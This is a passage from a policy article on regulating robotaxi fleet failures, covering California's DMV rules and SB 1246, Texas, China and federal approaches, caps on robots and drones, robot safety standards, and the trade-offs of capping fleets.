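Since July, robotaxi companies have also had to keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car needs a voice link that reaches a person just as quickly. The staff who answer must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.

The rule addresses one of the worst failures of the blackout, when a city employee spent 53 minutes on hold. But complying with it in a large emergency requires a lot of staff. If officials make 30 calls in ten minutes and each call lasts five minutes, an average of 15 staff will be on the phone at once. The rule also sets no deadline for moving the car after someone answers.

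SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, criticised the DMV for dropping a proposed indicator on the outside of each car that would show emergency crews when the car was going to remain stopped. The agency described a crash near a freeway ramp where firefighters found several autonomous vehicles stopped close to an overturned vehicle. A firefighter can call the company to ask what one car will do next, but an outside indicator would save time when there are several.

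### Which stops companies have to report

Companies must now send the DMV quarterly reports on immobilised vehicles. The department previously learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

An immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, at the scene or remotely. At most about 64 of the 1,593 stops that Waymo counted in the December blackout would meet this definition, because the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. A car that waits 20 minutes for remote assistance and then continues by itself would not appear in the reports, even if it blocked a junction the whole time.

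The reports do contain some information about fleets. For each immobilisation, the company must state whether several of its vehicles were immobilised at the same time and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle. Commercial operators also report times and locations, so the DMV could work out how many cars were stranded at once. To measure the size of an event like the blackout, the DMV would need the same data for every stop longer than two minutes.

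Police can separately issue a notice of noncompliance when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The committee points out that the notices carry no set penalty. Each notice covers one car, so an officer who finds 20 cars blocking a street would have to fill in 20 forms.

### The power to shrink a fleet

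Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The department did not want to shut the service down, so it had to persuade Cruise to cut its fleet by half, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

The fleet cut did not last long enough to show whether it worked. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise lost its driverless permits that month, and General Motors later closed the service. Cutting a fleet leaves fewer cars that can block a street, but it does not improve each car's ability to recognise a person underneath it.

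The DMV can now order such a cut, reducing the number of cars a company runs each day in a particular area. It can also restrict where, when and on what kinds of road they drive. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's driverless cars from freeways was a restriction by road type. If the department finds an imminent hazard, a restriction can take effect immediately. The company can request a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

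Limiting the fleet in one area is more useful than limiting it across the state, because a company with 4,000 cars can still put too many of them in one district. But the rules don't specify how many cars are too many, and the DMV's power to set these limits is mainly for responding to trouble that has already occurred. The DMV is also unlikely to issue an order within the 15 minutes that a queue for remote assistance may take to form.

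A company also does not need the DMV's permission to enlarge its fleet. It must apply to amend its permit before it adds a new area, road type or vehicle model, changes its operating hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. But it could go from 1,000 cars to 5,000 in the same city without an amended permit, even though that may change the risk far more than an extra hour of service would.

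The testing that the DMV requires before deployment can also miss fleet hazards. For most types of car, a company must first complete 50,000 test miles on public roads. It could do this with 25 cars driving 2,000 miles each, which would provide no evidence about what happens when a thousand cars request help in the same hour.

Companies must include in their application a safety case, a structured argument that their operation is safe, and explain what they will do when cars stop because a communication network has failed. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the safety case and can request more information. It could therefore ask for a simulated blackout with the full planned fleet, but the rules do not require one.

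### The penalty for blocking emergency crews

Under California's Senate Bill 1246, robotaxi companies will face penalties when their cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that is still in the way 30 minutes after an emergency official asks the company to send a local incident technician, a person who can move or tow the car. For example, if a robotaxi stops across a fire station's exit at 5:00 p.m. and the fire crew asks for a technician at 5:20, after remote staff have tried to move the car, the penalty applies only if it is still there after 5:50.

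The law also requires companies to send technicians immediately, with a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of California's cities that companies had no legal duty to help at the scene before the law passed.

Penalties can add up to more than the cost of suspending service. If 40 cars each obstruct emergency crews for long enough, the maximum penalty is $400,000. An 800-car fleet providing 630 rides an hour at $20 each would lose $12,600 by suspending service for an hour. A company that expects even a modest chance of the full penalty would save money by suspending service early. However, courts may impose much less and can consider causes beyond the company's control.

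#### A legal definition of a fleet failure

SB 1246 also defines a fleetwide failure as an event that immobilises a "substantial number" of a company's vehicles in one local jurisdiction or makes them unable to operate safely, or that is likely to do either. The event must arise from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system.

The definition is close to that of a common trigger, but it requires the cause to be something the cars share. A mistaken command to a whole fleet would clearly qualify. The December blackout probably would too, because the cars shared software and a remote assistance team. The July fireworks jam is less clear, because much of the trouble came from crowds and closed roads. The law also does not specify how many cars count as a substantial number.

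When such a failure could create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, the company must immediately tell local officials where the affected cars are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians to cars it cannot recover remotely. These steps would have spared dispatchers some of their 31 calls to Waymo during the blackout, and would help fire crews choose a route before they reach a blocked street.

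A less prominent part of SB 1246 may do more to prevent these failures. Companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for help, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the cars' connections. In the earlier example of 800 cars that each send ten requests an hour, a company would need at least 67 people. A company with 20 would have to hire more, reduce the number of requests or run fewer cars. The rule therefore indirectly limits fleet size, and the limit rises as the company adds staff or improves its software.

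The requirement for communication capacity is weaker, because each company only has to support the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that its own hazard analysis identifies. If that analysis leaves out a citywide blackout, the number will be too low.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the bill as rigid and a departure from performance-based regulation. The objection has some merit, because a rule written around today's remote assistants could become outdated if cars stop needing them. But the staffing duty is itself a performance requirement, because it requires that cars get an answer immediately and lets the company decide how.

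### Texas, China and the American federal government

Texas regulates more lightly. Since late May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to have state authorisation to operate driverless vehicles commercially. They must certify, among other things, that a vehicle can follow traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails. They must also give emergency crews a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can restrict or suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public, but it doesn't cap fleet size. The minimal risk requirement applies to each vehicle separately, so a thousand cars that all stopped in their lanes might each meet it.

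After the Wuhan stoppage, China froze new permits across the industry, and companies carried out self-inspections during the freeze, which had ended by July 2026. A freeze keeps fleets from growing while regulators look for a fault, but it does not remove cars that already have permits. Self-inspection is a weak check when the operator has not disclosed the cause of a failure, because outsiders cannot tell whether other companies looked for the right fault.

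In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. In July 2026 it warned robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). NHTSA can order recalls, which work well for a software fault that every car has, but a shortage of remote assistants may not count as a vehicle defect.

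The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a federal bill from Kevin Mullin, a San Francisco-area congressman, would give NHTSA a more direct role. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reported that the bill would require a 24-hour hotline, response plans for emergency staff and a way for officials to create geofences. NHTSA would also develop national emergency standards. In the statement KQED quoted, Waymo supported efforts to standardise how companies work with emergency crews but did not endorse the bill.

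The bill would extend some of California's requirements to other states, but as announced it contained no extra money for training public safety agencies. A small city could therefore have the right to send a geofence message but no one who knows how to send it.

### Rules that set a number

Some regulators have capped the number of robots. In December 2017, San Francisco limited pavement delivery robots to three per company and nine in the city. The permits were for testing, and a person had to stay within 30 feet of each robot.

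In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed much higher caps in its draft Part 108, which covers drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. A company with a basic permit could have up to 100 active drones for deliveries, or 25 for work such as surveying or farming. Larger delivery fleets would need an operating certificate, which involves closer FAA oversight and a formal system for managing safety.

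Federal law also caps the number of road vehicles that NHTSA can exempt from a safety standard, such as cars without a steering wheel. The cap has traditionally been 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year.

| Rule | Cap | Fleet hazard it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco pavement robots, 2017 | 3 per company and 9 in the city | Two robots side by side on a narrow pavement |
| Cruise's agreement, 2023 | 50 cars by day and 150 by night | Many of those cars on one street |
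| FAA proposal for basic delivery permits, 2025 | 100 active drones per company | Several companies over one neighbourhood |
| Federal exemption for road vehicles | 2,500 new vehicles per manufacturer a year | All of them in one city |

San Francisco's citywide cap is the only one of these that covers several companies together. If ten delivery companies each flew 100 drones over the same suburb, all could comply with the FAA's proposed cap while 1,000 drones shared the airspace. The proposal addresses conflicts between flights separately from the cap, through traffic management services like those already used near Dallas.

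The drone caps also determine how much oversight a company needs. A company can grow past 100 drones by meeting stricter requirements. California could similarly require a new review when a robotaxi fleet in one city passes a certain size. The threshold could be somewhat arbitrary without doing much harm, because a company that passed it would face more scrutiny, not a ban.

### Where robot safety standards stop

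Companies rely heavily on technical standards in factories and warehouses. These standards cover some hazards that several robots create together, but mostly let the site's designer decide the size of the fleet.

ISO 3691-4 is the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. It sets requirements for braking, speed and detecting people, and for preparing the floor where the trucks drive. For example, a truck's path normally needs half a metre of clearance on each side so that a person has somewhere to stand. The standard covers "trucks and their systems", which can include control equipment away from the truck. But it does not limit how many trucks can share an area, and it excludes requirements for power sources. A site could meet the requirements for safe charging contacts and still overload its electricity supply by charging every truck at once.

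ISO 3691-4 also does not apply where members of the public may be unaware of the hazards. A fleet in a hospital corridor or a library therefore needs other rules. Visitors there are less prepared for a blocked exit than trained warehouse workers are.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms. Part 1 deals with the robot, and Part 2 deals with its application and the cell, the work area that contains the robot and its equipment. If two arms could trap a worker between them, the company that builds the cell has to consider both arms together, even if each is safe alone. This check stops at the boundary of the cell, so it would not detect the hazard of 30 cells all restarting at the same moment after a power cut.

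The American standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08, comes closer to regulating a fleet. Its second part requires integrators, the companies that install one robot or a whole fleet at a site, to assess the risks of the robots in the place where they will work. This assessment should include blocked exits and crowded aisles. But the standard sets no maximum number of robots and applies only within a site. Two neighbouring warehouses that share an electricity cable could each complete a sound assessment and still overload the cable together.

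UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It calls for a safety case that includes the people, maintenance and infrastructure that the product depends on. In that safety case, a robotaxi company could argue that its remote assistance would cope with a blackout. But UL 4600 sets no minimum level of performance, so it does not limit how many cars may stop at once or how long they may wait for help. Unless someone asks about hazards of the fleet as a whole, an assessor could accept a safety case that covers each car thoroughly but the fleet only briefly.

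These gaps are understandable, because the safe number of trucks depends on each building's exits, aisles and electricity supply. A truck's stopping distance, by contrast, is much the same in any warehouse with a similar floor, so a committee can test it. A standard could still require every site to calculate and record its safe number of trucks, as fire rules do for the number of people in a room.

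### Whether cities should cap robotaxi fleets

After the July fireworks jam, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". He wants companies to prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before their cars operate at major events, KQED reported. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the company had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches.

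That record is useful, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Those events may have had better road access and working mobile networks. A fleet can also handle many ordinary crowds before it encounters a combination of conditions that stops it.

The best argument against a cap is that robotaxis seem to be safer than human drivers. Sataua reports that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to the places where its cars operate, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. If a cap removes robotaxis and people drive instead, more people will probably be hurt.

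A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, permanently cutting a fleet from 800 cars to 192 would lose about 11,600 rides a day. Suppose each ride is five miles long, a human driver replaces every one, and human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. An 82% reduction would leave robotaxis with 0.72. The cap then causes

$$11{,}600 \times 5 \times \frac{4 - 0.72}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.19$$

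extra injury crashes a day, or about 70 a year. If the operator instead applied the cap only during two 12-hour emergencies a year, the expected number would be about 0.2 a year. The true cost would be lower in both cases if some passengers took a bus or walked. Even so, a permanent cap this strict would have to prevent a great deal of harm to be worthwhile, while a temporary one would not.

#### What crash rates leave out

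Waymo's crash figures are not enough to decide how large a fleet should be, because they do not measure what happens when many cars fail at once. At a rate of $\lambda$ crashes per mile, a fleet that drives $M$ miles has $\lambda M$ crashes on average, whether one car drives them all or a thousand cars share them. The harm from stopped cars, however, depends on when they stop. A thousand stops in the same hour can keep ambulances from crossing a city, while the same number spread over a year may cause only small delays.

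Delays to ambulances do not count as crashes, so two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one came to a complete standstill twice a year.

More miles also don't provide much more evidence about rare fleet failures. If a certain kind of crash has never happened in 270 million independent miles, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one per 90 million miles. For a stoppage across a whole city, the evidence depends on how long the fleet has operated there. After two years without one, the 95% upper limit is still 1.5 stoppages a year. Doubling the number of cars doubles the miles driven in a given period but leaves that limit unchanged. Part of the record would also come from when the fleet was smaller and may have been less likely to overload its remote assistants.

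Lurie's argument and Waymo's figures are therefore compatible. Robotaxis can be much safer than human drivers on an ordinary trip and still be poorly prepared for a blackout. A fixed cap would reduce the emergency risk by giving up some of the safety benefit on ordinary trips, even for a company that had solved the problem.

A better rule would let a fleet grow as its operator shows that it can handle an emergency. For example, before a company went from 1,000 to 2,000 cars in a city, the DMV could require a drill with as many help requests as 2,000 cars would send in a blackout. The company could add the cars if its remote assistants kept up and technicians could reach the stranded cars quickly enough. Otherwise, it could hire more people or fix the software and try again.
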